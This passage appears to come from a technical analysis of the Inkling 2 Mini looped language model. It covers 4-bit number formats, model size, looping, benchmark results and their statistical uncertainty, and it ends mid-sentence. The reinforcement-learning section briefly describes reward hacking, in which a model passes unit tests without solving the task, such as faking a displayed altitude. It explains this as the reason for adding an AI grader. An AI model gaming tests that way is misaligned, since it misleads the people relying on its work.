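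The backward pass has a different problem. Its corrections are averages over many tokens, so random rounding errors mostly cancel out, as Thinking Machines Lab explains. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel, and they build up over thousands of steps. The lab therefore uses **stochastic rounding**. If the nearest available values are 3 and 4, ordinary rounding always turns 3.2 into 3. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 with a probability of 80% and into 4 with a probability of 20%, which gives the right average:

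$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 4 = 3.2$$

In the lab's largest jobs, this recipe sped up pre-training by 8% compared with using MXFP8 throughout. NVFP4 runs three times as fast as MXFP8, but the forward pass, where the lab uses it, is only about a third of the arithmetic in training. Even if the whole forward pass ran three times as fast, total training time would fall by just 22%. The actual gain is smaller because the lab uses NVFP4 only in the expert layers, and the chips also spend time on attention and on sending data to each other.

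Inkling 2 Small is the largest model the lab knows of that was trained with 4-bit forward passes from start to finish. The method produced a competitive model with 594 billion parameters, but the results don't show how much better the model would have been at higher precision.

Converting a model afterwards can also work well. The model-hosting company FriendliAI tested the earlier Inkling-Small before and after conversion to MXFP4, a format similar to NVFP4 but coarser, with blocks of 32 values and power-of-two scale factors. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 89.2% to 88.0%. This is a difference of 12 answers out of 990, which could be due to chance. The score on an audio test rose by 0.8 points.

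The exception was BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The share of exactly correct calls rose only from 76.5% to 76.8%, but an average across categories fell by 5.6 points. That average gives a category with 20 questions as much weight as one with 1,000, so the loss was probably concentrated in a few small categories. Such a loss matters for a model built for agent work, but with so few questions, a drop of this size could also be due to chance.

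Native 4-bit training probably gives modestly better quality than careful conversion to 4-bit after training. It also lets the lab skip calibration, and people download the same weights the lab trained and tested.

### Where the 20 gigabytes come from

If all 26.4 billion weights were in NVFP4, the file would be about 15 gigabytes:

$$\frac{26.4 \text{ billion} \times 4.5 \text{ bits}}{8 \text{ bits per byte}} \approx 14.9 \text{ GB}$$

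The other five gigabytes come from parts stored at higher precision. Hugging Face describes the expert weights as a mix of NVFP4 and MXFP8. If the experts are spread evenly over the 24 layers, the last four layers have a sixth of the expert parameters, or 4.1 billion.

The 1.9 billion parameters outside the experts are probably in BF16. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, the 4-bit version of the first Inkling stores only the experts that the router chooses from in NVFP4. Attention and the experts that every token uses stay in BF16. Hugging Face's *Inkling Small MXFP4* describes the same split in a converted copy of Inkling-Small. The copy's developer compressed the experts, which make up most of the weights, and left everything "quality-sensitive" in BF16.

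| Part of the model | Parameters | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in layers 1–20 | 20.4 billion | NVFP4 | 11.5 GB |
| Experts in layers 21–24 | 4.1 billion | MXFP8 | 4.2 GB |
| Everything else | 1.9 billion | BF16 (assumed) | 3.7 GB |
| Total | 26.4 billion | | 19.4 GB |

This is close to the published figure of about 20 gigabytes. Part of the difference may be the drafter included with the model, a small add-on that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation.

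The size of Unsloth's copy of the model supports the estimate. The copy leaves the NVFP4 experts unchanged and stores everything else in BF16, including the weights that were in MXFP8. Going from 8.25 to 16 bits for each of 4.1 billion weights should add 4.0 gigabytes, and Unsloth lists the copy at 24 gigabytes, four more than the original. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* also supports the expert count. The model took up 51 gigabytes with the experts in BF16 and most of the rest compressed, and 24.5 billion expert parameters would account for 49 of those gigabytes.

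The same method gives the approximate size of the model with only one of the two savings, or with neither:

| | 384 experts per layer | 128 experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights in BF16 | 151 GB | 53 GB |
| The Mini's mix of formats | 51 GB | 19 GB |

The MacBook Pro in the flight demonstration had 48 gigabytes of memory, so the lab needed both savings to fit the model on it.

### Reinforcement learning

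After pre-training, labs usually train a model further with **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Thinking Machines has described this stage for Inkling 2 Small. The Mini has similar strengths and may have gained some of them from its own reinforcement learning, from its larger teacher, or from both.

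The lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. It varied the programs that connect the model to files and tools, so that the model wouldn't depend on any one of them. It also varied how these programs shorten the record of earlier work when a task exceeds the context window.

For many tasks, the lab supplemented unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right results, with an AI agent that also graded how the model approached the task. It did this because a model can learn to pass unit tests without solving the problem. For example, a model asked to stop a plane from falling through a runway might change the displayed altitude so that it never drops below zero, which would pass the test even though the plane still falls.

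Reinforcement learning gains more from 4-bit weights than pre-training does, running 20% faster than with MXFP8 in the lab's largest jobs. Each attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the chips have to reread the active weights from memory for each token. Using the same number formats throughout also keeps the model that makes the attempts close to the one being trained. If the two rounded their weights differently, they would assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the corrections made during training would be less accurate.

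## What more passes improve and what they do not

To find out which tasks benefit from looping, the lab built a variable-loop model, TML-d24-varloop-research, and released it alongside the Mini. It has the same size and layout as the Mini, but users can choose the number of passes each time they run it. Thinking Machines reports results for up to ten passes, twice the maximum used in training.

The weights are the same at every depth, so any consistent change in the score comes from the passes. Comparing depths is a good way to measure what passes do for one model, but it exaggerates the advantage of a looped model over an ordinary one. The lab also trained the variable-loop model's weights to work at greater depths, so a model trained only for one pass would probably do better at one pass. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of looped mixture-of-experts models, shows that this handicap can be large.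 A model trained with exactly two passes did much worse when cut to one, by 0.121 bits per byte of text. If a token averages four bytes, the model then gave the correct next token a probability about 29% lower.

At three passes, the variable-loop model and Inkling 2 Mini score less than a point apart on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. But on JobBench, which covers office work, the variable-loop model scores 63.8% and the Mini only 49.6%, so their training must have differed in more than whether the number of passes varied.

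### Scores at one, three and five passes

Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the lab's model card, lists the variable-loop model's scores at three depths. The bottom row of this selection shows the computation per token.

| Test | Task | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming tasks | 0.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
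| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 56.3% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| MMMU Pro | University-level questions with images | 63.6% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| PerceptionBench | Visual perception | 45.5% | 53.9% | 52.7% |
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | Converting page images to text | 86.6% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| Weight activations per token | | 3.4 billion | 5.4 billion | 7.4 billion |

Most of the gain comes by the third pass. Going from three passes to five takes 37% more computation per token and changes each of these scores by less than two points. Based on these results, the lab's choice of three passes for the Mini looks sensible.

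A moderate loss of reliability at each step could explain the near-total failure on DeepSWE at one pass, even if the model kept much of its ability to program, because long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task consists of 50 steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at 98.5% of steps will complete about 47% of tasks, while one that succeeds at 90.5% will complete about 0.7%. This is only a rough picture of the gap in the table, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. Converting a page image to text doesn't involve such a chain of decisions, and the model reaches 86.6% with one pass.

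### Long texts and chains of steps

More passes also improve the variable-loop model's results on GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2, two tests of how well a model can use a very long input.

A GraphWalks question contains a long list of one-way links between points. In a breadth-first search (BFS), the model has to start at one point and find every point a given number of links away. A tiny version might list these links:

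```
A → B,  A → C,  B → D,  C → E,  D → F
```

The points exactly two links from A are D and E. To find them, the model must first find B and C, then search the list again for links that start at either one. A real question has far more links, and the ones needed may be scattered across hundreds of pages of text.

In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which a user makes many similar requests. The user might ask four times for a poem about tapirs, and in between ask for stories about tapirs and poems about other animals. The final instruction could be to repeat the third poem about tapirs. The model has to find the matching poems, keep track of their order and copy the right one.

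The layout of the attention layers may explain part of the improvement. Only global layers can reach the whole text. If each block of six layers has one, as seems likely, the model runs a global layer four times per token with one pass. Each additional pass adds two runs, making eight with three passes and 12 with five. In GraphWalks, the model could find B and C in one global layer and use them to search for D and E in the next.

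Both tests involve some **serial reasoning**, in which each step needs the result of the previous one. A simpler example is tracking a ball hidden under the left of three cups. Swapping the left and middle cups moves the ball to the middle, swapping the middle and right cups moves it to the right, and swapping the left and right cups moves it back to the left. To work out where the ball is after the third swap, a player needs to know where it was after the second.

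A model can handle such a problem by writing down the ball's position after every swap. Otherwise, it has to do every step as it runs through its layers. It can take some shortcuts, such as combining two swaps into one before applying them, but a long enough sequence will still exceed the available depth. The variable-loop model does 132 layer runs per token with ten passes and 48 with three.

Thinking Machines reports that the variable-loop model kept improving up to ten passes on the lab's benchmark of serial reasoning. The model could also do longer tasks without writing any reasoning at three passes than at one. The serial result is more surprising because the lab never trained the looped layers to run for ten passes. It suggests that the layers learned a step that is useful to repeat, like the averaging rule for square roots. However, ten passes require 12.4 billion weight activations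 per token, 2.3 times as many as three passes.

### Factual knowledge

The variable-loop model got no better with more passes on four tests of knowledge.

**AA-Omniscience**, from Artificial Analysis, has difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A question in this style would be which section of the US tax code covers like-kind exchanges (section 1031). The main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, while declining to answer costs nothing:

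$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 20 scores −20. If it declined 40 of the questions it got wrong, it would score +20 without knowing any more facts. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at judging when to decline, but more passes apparently didn't help with that either. Inkling 2 Mini's score is similar to those of other models its size.

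**SimpleQA Verified** is a cleaned-up selection from an older set of short factual questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). **SimpleVQA** and **WorldVQA** contain similar questions about images, such as what a photographed bridge is called or exactly which species a bird is.

The lab's explanation is that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters. If the name Michio Sugeno isn't in the weights, running the same weights again won't supply it. More passes can help with the cup problem because the question contains all the information the model needs to work out the answer.

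Many questions, such as the earlier one about the birthplace of the author of *Dracula*, require a model to recall facts and reason with them. More passes can help with the reasoning, as they did in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments. SimpleQA questions mostly require the model to recall one fact, so another pass has little to do.

### The evidence from Ouro

The lab changed the number of passes after training, which can't add facts to the weights, so the flat knowledge scores show only that extra passes don't help the model retrieve facts it already stores. Looping might still help a model store more facts during training, for instance by packing them more efficiently. To test this, researchers have to train looped and unlooped models and compare how much each has learned.

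Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, as part of their work on Ouro, ByteDance's family of looped models. They used an established method of training small models on artificial facts, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The birth months of a million invented people, for example, come to about 3.6 million bits. The looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at tasks that required combining facts.

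At two bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Mini could store about 53 billion bits, or 6.6 gigabytes, however many passes it makes. Before the lab removed two-thirds of its experts, the limit would have been about 150 billion bits. These figures are rough because the Mini is far larger than the models used in experiments on storage capacity and keeps most of its weights in four bits.

The released Ouro models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers four times. On most benchmarks, they match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively. Looping did not change how much knowledge models stored in their tests, so Zhu and colleagues attribute this advantage to better use of knowledge.

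If a simple factual question gains nothing from another pass, a model could save time by stopping early. Ouro has an **exit gate** for this purpose, similar to the halting function in the Universal Transformer. It gives a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping after pass $j$, and the probability of having stopped by pass $n$ is

$$1 - (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_n)$$

With values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, this probability is 0.2 after the first pass, 0.6 after the second and 0.84 after the third. If the user sets the threshold at 0.8, the model gives the answer from the third pass.

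The gate is difficult to train, because later passes usually predict better at first. Training then favours them, which improves them further, until the gate always chooses the last pass. The researchers countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over several passes. In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate on how much each pass had reduced the prediction error, $I$. The target probability of continuing was

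$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(I - 0.005)}}$$

A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no reduction gives 0.44. In practice, users may not save any computation. Raschka found that Ouro's published code on Hugging Face runs all four passes before selecting which pass's output to use.

### When extra passes stop helping

More passes can also make a model worse. The two-pass model in *LoopTitan* lost accuracy when it ran with three passes, though only about a sixth as much as when it ran with one. A model trained for a fixed number of passes can come to depend on that number, because its final layers have only received lists that went through the loop that many times.

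Training with three or four passes from the start avoided this problem but brought no improvement over two. That comparison kept the total at 18 layer runs, so the extra passes didn't make the network deeper. It is a fair test of reusing layers more often at a fixed depth, but it doesn't rule out gains from extra depth, which the variable-loop model adds.

*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with looped mixture-of-experts models. Each layer adds to the numbers that represent a token, so those numbers can grow with every pass until the calculation becomes unstable. The router also tends to choose the same experts for a token on each pass. If the Mini's router does this, a token will use closer to eight different experts in each looped layer than the possible 24, and the later passes will reach few facts that the first pass missed.

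*Looping Beyond Twice* describes a model that quickly became unstable as the number of passes grew. The researchers fixed this by shrinking the additions, feeding the original input back in at every pass and giving each pass its own router. In their first runs, they adjusted the number of experts per token to keep computation almost constant, and prediction improved up to four passes. In separate runs with more passes, the best average over seven tests came at 12 passes, although the gains had become small by then.

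Training with a varying number of passes, as Huginn's developers did, is another way to keep a model working at several depths, but it gives the model less practice at the depth people will use. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, found that Huginn's broad range of depths diluted training more than necessary, and got better predictions by adjusting the range during training. This gives the lab a good reason to offer a fixed three-pass model for everyday use and keep the adjustable one for research.

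Adding passes also doesn't remove the need for stored weights. In the small models tested in *How to Loop MoE* (2026), doubling the experts per layer from eight to 16 raised the probability of the correct next token by about 3.9% with two passes and 5.0% with eight passes. Removing experts may therefore hurt a looped model more than an ordinary one. This effect may be smaller in the Mini, which has 128 experts per layer, because each additional expert helps less as their number grows.

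### Looking facts up

Inkling 2 Mini uses search and other tools to make up for its limited knowledge, and more passes help it do this. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the variable-loop model's score rises from 29.4% at one pass to 65.7% at three and 71.0% at five. The search results supply the missing facts, but the model still has to decide what to search for next, compare sources and keep track of what it has found.

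This matters most when the model runs offline. A flight simulator is a favourable demonstration because it relies on physics and programming methods that appear in many textbooks and tutorials. A programmer who plans to use an obscure library on a plane should download its documentation before boarding so that the model can search it.

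## Coding, agent and vision benchmark results

Thinking Machines claims that Inkling 2 Mini beats every open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on tests such as DeepSWE and the Vals Index. The published scores put it first on several programming and tool-use tests, but most of its leads over the closest rival, Qwen3.8 27B, are small enough that chance or different test conditions could explain them.

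The lab compares the Mini with four other open-weight models. Qwen3.8 27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer are dense models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is a mixture-of-experts model with 124.5 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, so the claim about models under 100 billion parameters does not cover it.

Thinking Machines reports that the Mini scores higher than every comparable model on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro v2, and that only Qwen3.8 27B beats it on other tests of coding agents.

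All the scores below are Thinking Machines Lab's own. Ollama and Unsloth repeat most of the scores for the Mini. The scores for Qwen come from a German news report, Cornelißen's *Inkling 2 Mini: Coding-Modell für den Laptop* (2026).

| Test | Task | Inkling 2 Mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming tasks | 48.2% | Qwen3.8 27B: 42.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 79.2% | Qwen3.8 27B: 77.8% |
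| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Work on a command line | 71.6% | Qwen3.8 27B: 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | Larger changes to real software | 77.9% | Ahead of all comparable models |
| Vals Index v2.2 | Professional work | 46.5% | First among open models under 100 billion parameters |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 82.7% | Qwen3.8 27B: 77.3% |
| DeepSearchQA | Research on the web | 85.3% | First among open models of similar size |

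The Mini clearly improves on the lab's earlier work. The first Inkling, with 37 times as many parameters, scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July, according to Raschka. In the same comparison, the much larger open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, so the limit of 100 billion parameters matters to the lab's claim.

The Mini also comes close to the much larger Inkling 2 Small on PMPP-Hard. PMPP-Hard tests kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that run on graphics processors to make them faster. This work depends more on reasoning about memory and timing than on knowing facts, so it suits a looped model.

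### How the main coding tests work

**SWE-bench Verified** has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and one report, and has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used for grading. Suppose the report is that a calendar function rejects 29 February. The graders run tests that failed before the fix, such as entering 29 February 2028, and tests that already passed, such as rejecting 30 February. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

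*Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the Mini's 79.2% comes from a "bash-only" run, in which the model can only type commands into a terminal. The model has no special tools for searching or editing files, so the result depends less on the program around it.

**SWE-bench Pro** uses the same kind of grading for larger jobs, which often involve changes to several files. The data company Scale AI created the original version. The lab reports that the Mini scored 77.9% on the hard part of version 2, which has only 51 tasks.

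**DeepSWE** has 113 long engineering tasks. In each, an agent works on a software project and commits its changes. The graders then test the committed code in a clean, separate environment, because leftovers from the agent's session could hide a fault. For example, an agent might install a missing package by hand without listing it in the project, so the code works only on the agent's machine.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, which the lab used, introduced the clean environment. The developers also removed tests that passed or failed at random, according to the project's own results page (DeepSWE, 2026). Success rates and model rankings stayed close to those in the first version, which suggests that the earlier problems had not distorted the results much.

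*DeepSWE Benchmark Report*, an unofficial analysis, covers 13,424 attempts by agents built on 19 models. The Mini's 48.2% success rate is well above their average of 32.9%, although that average mixes strong and weak models. The attempts cost $64,697 in total, or about $4.80 each, which helps explain why tests of this kind have so few tasks.

The **Vals Index**, from the testing company Vals AI, combines tests of professional work in areas such as finance, law and programming. The model may have to answer a question about a company's accounts in one test and build software in another, and each test has its own rule for success. The Mini's 46.5% is therefore an average of several scores, not the share of tasks it completed. Because the index includes programming, a lead on it partly overlaps as evidence with a lead on the coding tests.

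### How much could be luck

With 51 tasks, each one is worth about two points on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard. If the tasks are a random sample of difficult programming work, the standard error for a score $p$ on $n$ tasks is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.779 \times 0.221}{51}} \approx 0.058$$

or about six percentage points. The usual 95% range is about twice that in each direction, which here runs from 67% to 89%. If another model's score came from a separate sample of 51 tasks, it would have to be below about 60% for the gap to be twice its standard error.

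The true error is somewhat smaller, because the lab must have run each task more than once. In a single run of 51 tasks, a score of 77.9% would mean 39.7 solved tasks, which is impossible. It takes at least four attempts per task to get 77.9%, with 159 successes out of 204. Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck in each attempt, but not the error from using only 51 tasks to represent programming.

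DeepSWE is better, with 113 tasks, but that is still a small sample. Each model's score has a standard error of nearly five points. The Mini leads Qwen by six points, or about seven tasks. If the two results are independent, the standard error of that difference is 6.6 points.

The two models' results aren't fully independent, because both models worked on the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. This makes the comparison more precise, because it depends only on the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose the Mini solved 17 tasks that Qwen failed, and Qwen solved 10 that the Mini failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four, so the result favours the Mini but doesn't establish that it is better.

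On SWE-bench Verified, the scores correspond to 396 solved tasks for the Mini and 389 for Qwen. The 1.4-point gap is about half its standard error, which is too small to show which model is better. Qwen's lead on Terminal-Bench is also too small to do so. Version 2.0 of that test had 89 tasks, and if version 2.1 has as many, Qwen solved about one more task than the Mini.

### Different test conditions

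The lab notes under its coding charts that "evaluation setups vary by model". The charts show "reported" scores, so at least some of the rivals' figures probably come from their own developers. Raschka found that several of the rivals' scores in the first Inkling's release also came from outside reports, while the lab had run Terminal-Bench with an internal program. He concluded that small gaps between such results are hard to interpret.

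The same model can get different coding scores under different test conditions. One condition is the harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. Another is how much reasoning the model may write, which developers usually control with an effort setting. A third is the maximum length of an attempt, which was 256,000 tokens in the lab's coding tests of the first Inkling. If a rival's developer had stopped attempts at half that length, any task unfinished by then would have counted as a failure.

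Because the harness affects results, developers train add-ons that adapt a model to a particular one. Local Model Watch's *「Inkling-2-Mini-codex-adapted」コーディング最適化LoRAアダプタ* (2026) reported a small add-on, released two weeks after Inkling 2 Mini, that adapts the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Similar harness-specific add-ons for Qwen3.8 27B had come out on the same day as the Mini. The two models may therefore rank differently than in the lab's table, depending on which coding agent a programmer uses.

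A fair test would use the same harness and limits for both models, with several attempts per task. Even then, if the two results were independent, DeepSWE would need about 550 tasks, five times as many as it has, for a six-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

### Whether it leads every open model under 100 billion parameters

The lab makes this claim about particular benchmarks. Its DeepSWE figures support the claim when Inkling 2 Mini is compared with the other models in its chart: Qwen3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, two Gemma 4 models, Recursive Flint and a preview of Ripple-65B.

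Neither of the lab's coding charts includes Nanbeige4.3-33B, an open-weight model that also falls under the limit. According to Artificial Analysis, it ties with the Mini and Qwen3.8 27B on the Intelligence Index. That index covers much more than coding, so the tie doesn't contradict the lab's claim. But Nanbeige4.3-33B is clearly strong enough that the word "every" in that claim can't be verified without its DeepSWE score.

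At five passes, the lab's own variable-loop model matches the Mini on DeepSWE and scores slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, but it uses more computation per token.

The evidence suggests that the Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are about equally good at programming, with the Mini probably ahead on the longest tasks. Qwen3.8 27B scores higher on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, which contradicts Unsloth's claim that the Mini is the strongest agentic model for its size.

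### Tools and web research

The Mini's most convincing lead over Qwen is on MCP Atlas, where it scores 5.4 points higher. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside software. In MCP Atlas, the model receives a request in ordinary language and has to pick the right tools from many, call several of them in a sensible order and carry the results from one to the next. For example, it might have to look up a customer's last order in a database, check the delivery address on a map and work out the distance from the warehouse.

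The public part of MCP Atlas has 500 tasks. If the lab used that part, the gap is about twice its standard error, even without accounting for both models doing the same tasks. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap here than on the coding tests, though differences in setup could still contribute to it.

The lab also reports that the Mini scores higher than open models of similar size on two web research tests, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. DeepSearchQA questions often require a complete list, such as every country that meets three conditions, so the model has to determine when it has found everything.

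Graders can score such lists in two ways. They can count an answer as correct only if the whole list is right, or they can give partial credit with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct items}}{\text{items given} + \text{items in the true list}}$$

If the correct list has ten countries and the model names ten, eight of them correct, its F1 score is 0.8, but it scores 0 under the stricter rule. Ollama reports the Mini's 85.3% without naming the measure, so the figure may not be the share of questions the model answered perfectly.

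### Vision

The Mini scores 76.5% on **ScreenSpot Pro**, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen. The model receives a screenshot of professional software, such as a drawing or engineering program, and an instruction like "turn on the grid", and must give the position of the right button. The answer is correct if that point lies inside the button. These programs have hundreds of tiny controls, so a target may fill much less than 1% of the picture.

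The test has 1,581 instructions, so the standard error of the Mini's score is only about one point. An error rate of nearly one in four is high for a model that clicks on its own. If the Mini had the same success rate at each step of a five-click task and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish about 26% of such tasks. Agents can often see that a click did nothing and try again, though a wrong click on "Delete" is harder to undo. Everyday software also has larger buttons, so actual results should be better.

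The Mini scores 92.8% on **OmniDocBench**, where the model has to reproduce the content of a page from an image, including tables and formulas. Graders give credit for how close the output is to a correct transcript, so the score can come from many pages with a few small errors each. Anyone using the model to copy figures from invoices should still check them.

### Where it loses

Inkling 2 Mini comes first on 32 of the 48 benchmarks in the lab's full comparison with the four other models, according to Hugging Face, as quoted in らぼまる's Japanese news summary *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026). If all five models were equally good, each would come first on about ten, so luck alone can't explain 32 first places.

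The count of wins has weaknesses as a measure of overall quality. The lab chose the benchmarks, and many of them test similar skills, so one strength can produce several wins. A lead of 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified counts as much as one of 5.4 points on MCP Atlas. TrustList listed none of the scores because the lab had run the comparison itself.

Another model beats the Mini on the remaining third of the benchmarks. According to Cornelißen, Qwen3.8 27B does better on Terminal-Bench and in two areas that Thinking Machines Lab lists among the Mini's limitations.

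One is long conversations. A user planning a trip might set a budget, change the dates ten messages later and then ask for hotels. The model has to apply both the new dates and the original budget. Aleinikov likewise describes the Mini as giving up some conversational polish for coding speed, although he bases this on published material, not his own tests.

The other is instructions with many conditions. A user might ask for a product description in under 80 words that mentions the warranty twice, avoids the word "quality" and ends with a question. Missing any one condition makes the answer wrong. This can matter in programming too, because many teams give their coding agent a long file of rules about style, testing and which folders to leave alone. A model that fixes the bug but ignores one of the rules would still pass SWE-bench, which checks only whether the code works.

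The lab's list of limitations also includes the Mini's modest factual knowledge.

### Users' reports

Outside tests of the Mini's coding are still scarce two weeks after the release. The most detailed is in *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026), where the developer Caveman announces a fine-tuned version of the model that writes less reasoning and compares it with the original. Caveman therefore has an interest in the outcome.

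Caveman asked both models to build a small browser role-playing game and then convert it to 3D with the same rules. An automated check looked for errors and tested whether the controls worked. A person then played the game to test the camera and see whether characters could walk through walls. When a game failed, the model received the error messages or the player's notes and tried again.

Inkling 2 Mini produced two working games in 41 minutes, including repairs. The fine-tuned version took 19.5 minutes. Caveman treats this as an illustration because it was a single run of one pair of tasks. The Mini finished a larger job than the flight simulator, with a person checking the result, but took much longer than the few minutes in the lab's demonstration.

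The main complaint is that the Mini overthinks. One task was to write a short program that counts the items liked by at least a given number of people. The Mini found the right method almost immediately. It then worked through one of the supplied examples, misread a column, got 3 instead of 4, and went back to find the mistake. It also drafted the whole program in its reasoning before writing it again as the answer. The program was correct, but the reasoning took 778 tokens, compared with 48 for the fine-tuned version.

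Across nine benchmarks, the fine-tuned version matched the Mini's accuracy with 43% fewer reasoning tokens. If other testers get the same result, much of the Mini's re-checking lengthens the wait without improving its answers.

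## Tokens, compute and cost per task against Qwen3.8 27B

In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Mini used about 152,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with about 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B. Both models score 20. Thinking Machines, however, presents looping as a way to reach the right answer "with fewer tokens".

Both statements can be true, because the lab's claim compares the Mini's output with what the same model would produce with fewer passes, while Artificial Analysis compared the Mini with Qwen. Artificial Analysis also found that, despite its longer output, the Mini needs less computation per task than Qwen, costs about a sixth as much and takes about a quarter of the time. Cost and time depend heavily on which company hosts the model.

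### What the Intelligence Index tests

Artificial Analysis runs nine tests and combines the results into a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the tests and their weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
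| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in online business software | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long PDFs | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific research on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
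| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

For example, Inkling 2 Small scores 25% on FrontierCode, which adds 3.75 points to its total of 31.

Several of the tests are strict. In FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails any check that would stop the project's maintainer from accepting it. In AutomationBench, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, even if it reaches the goal.

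Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it, so developers can't easily train on them. The tie with Qwen is therefore valuable evidence, since Thinking Machines ran the Mini's coding tests itself. But the index mostly uses English text, so the Mini's ability to read screenshots has little effect on its score.

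Two models with the same score can have different strengths. Nanbeige4.3-33B also scores 20, but it is better than Qwen at command-line work and worse on knowledge. Some of the tests have few tasks, and one task in Terminal-Bench-Science is worth about 0.2 points on the whole index. If a model scored around 20% on every test, the limited number of tasks would give its total a standard error of a little over one point, so the tie shows only that the models are close.

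Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Qwen3.8 27B at 52, but that score is from version 4.1.1 of the index. That version included easier tests, such as GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis has since dropped, and used Terminal-Bench 2.1 instead of 4.0. Qwen's score fell from 52 to 20 because the tests changed, so the old score can't be used to compare it with the Mini.

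### The claim about fewer tokens

The lab's evidence comes from the variable-loop model, whose chain of thought grew shorter as the number of passes increased. If a model wrote 240,000 tokens per task with one pass and 152,000 with three, looping would save 88,000 tokens, but the model would still write more than a rival that used 110,000.

Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation, because going from one pass to three raises the Mini's weight activations per token from 3.4 billion to 5.4 billion. Three passes therefore save computation only if they shorten the output by more than

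$$1 - \frac{3.4}{5.4} \approx 37\%$$

In the example, the drop from 240,000 to 152,000 tokens would almost exactly offset the computation added by the extra passes. More passes can still be worthwhile because they also let the model solve harder tasks.

The lab's claim is about reaching the right answer, while Artificial Analysis averages over every task, including those the model fails. An agent that keeps trying repairs on a task it can't solve can write a lot of text and still score nothing. The two models may also split text into tokens differently, so 38% more tokens isn't necessarily 38% more text.

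Training affects output length at least as much as looping does. Artificial Analysis measured about 37,000 tokens per task for Inkling-Small and about 150,000 for its successor, Inkling 2 Small, and looping played no part in either figure. Inkling 2 Small produces almost exactly as many tokens as the Mini, so the Mini's long outputs probably come from the training that the second generation shares.

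Further training can also shorten the output. Caveman's fine-tuned version of the Mini used 43% fewer reasoning tokens in the developer's own tests. If all of the Mini's output on the index shrank by the same proportion, the Mini would write about 87,000 tokens per task, fewer than Qwen.

Qwen's figure comes from a high effort setting called "xhigh", and effort settings can change results a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. Qwen would probably generate fewer tokens at a lower setting, but it might also score below 20.

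### Compute per task

To estimate the computation a task requires, Artificial Analysis multiplies a model's active parameters by the number of tokens. For the Mini, it uses the count that includes each repeat of the looped layers:

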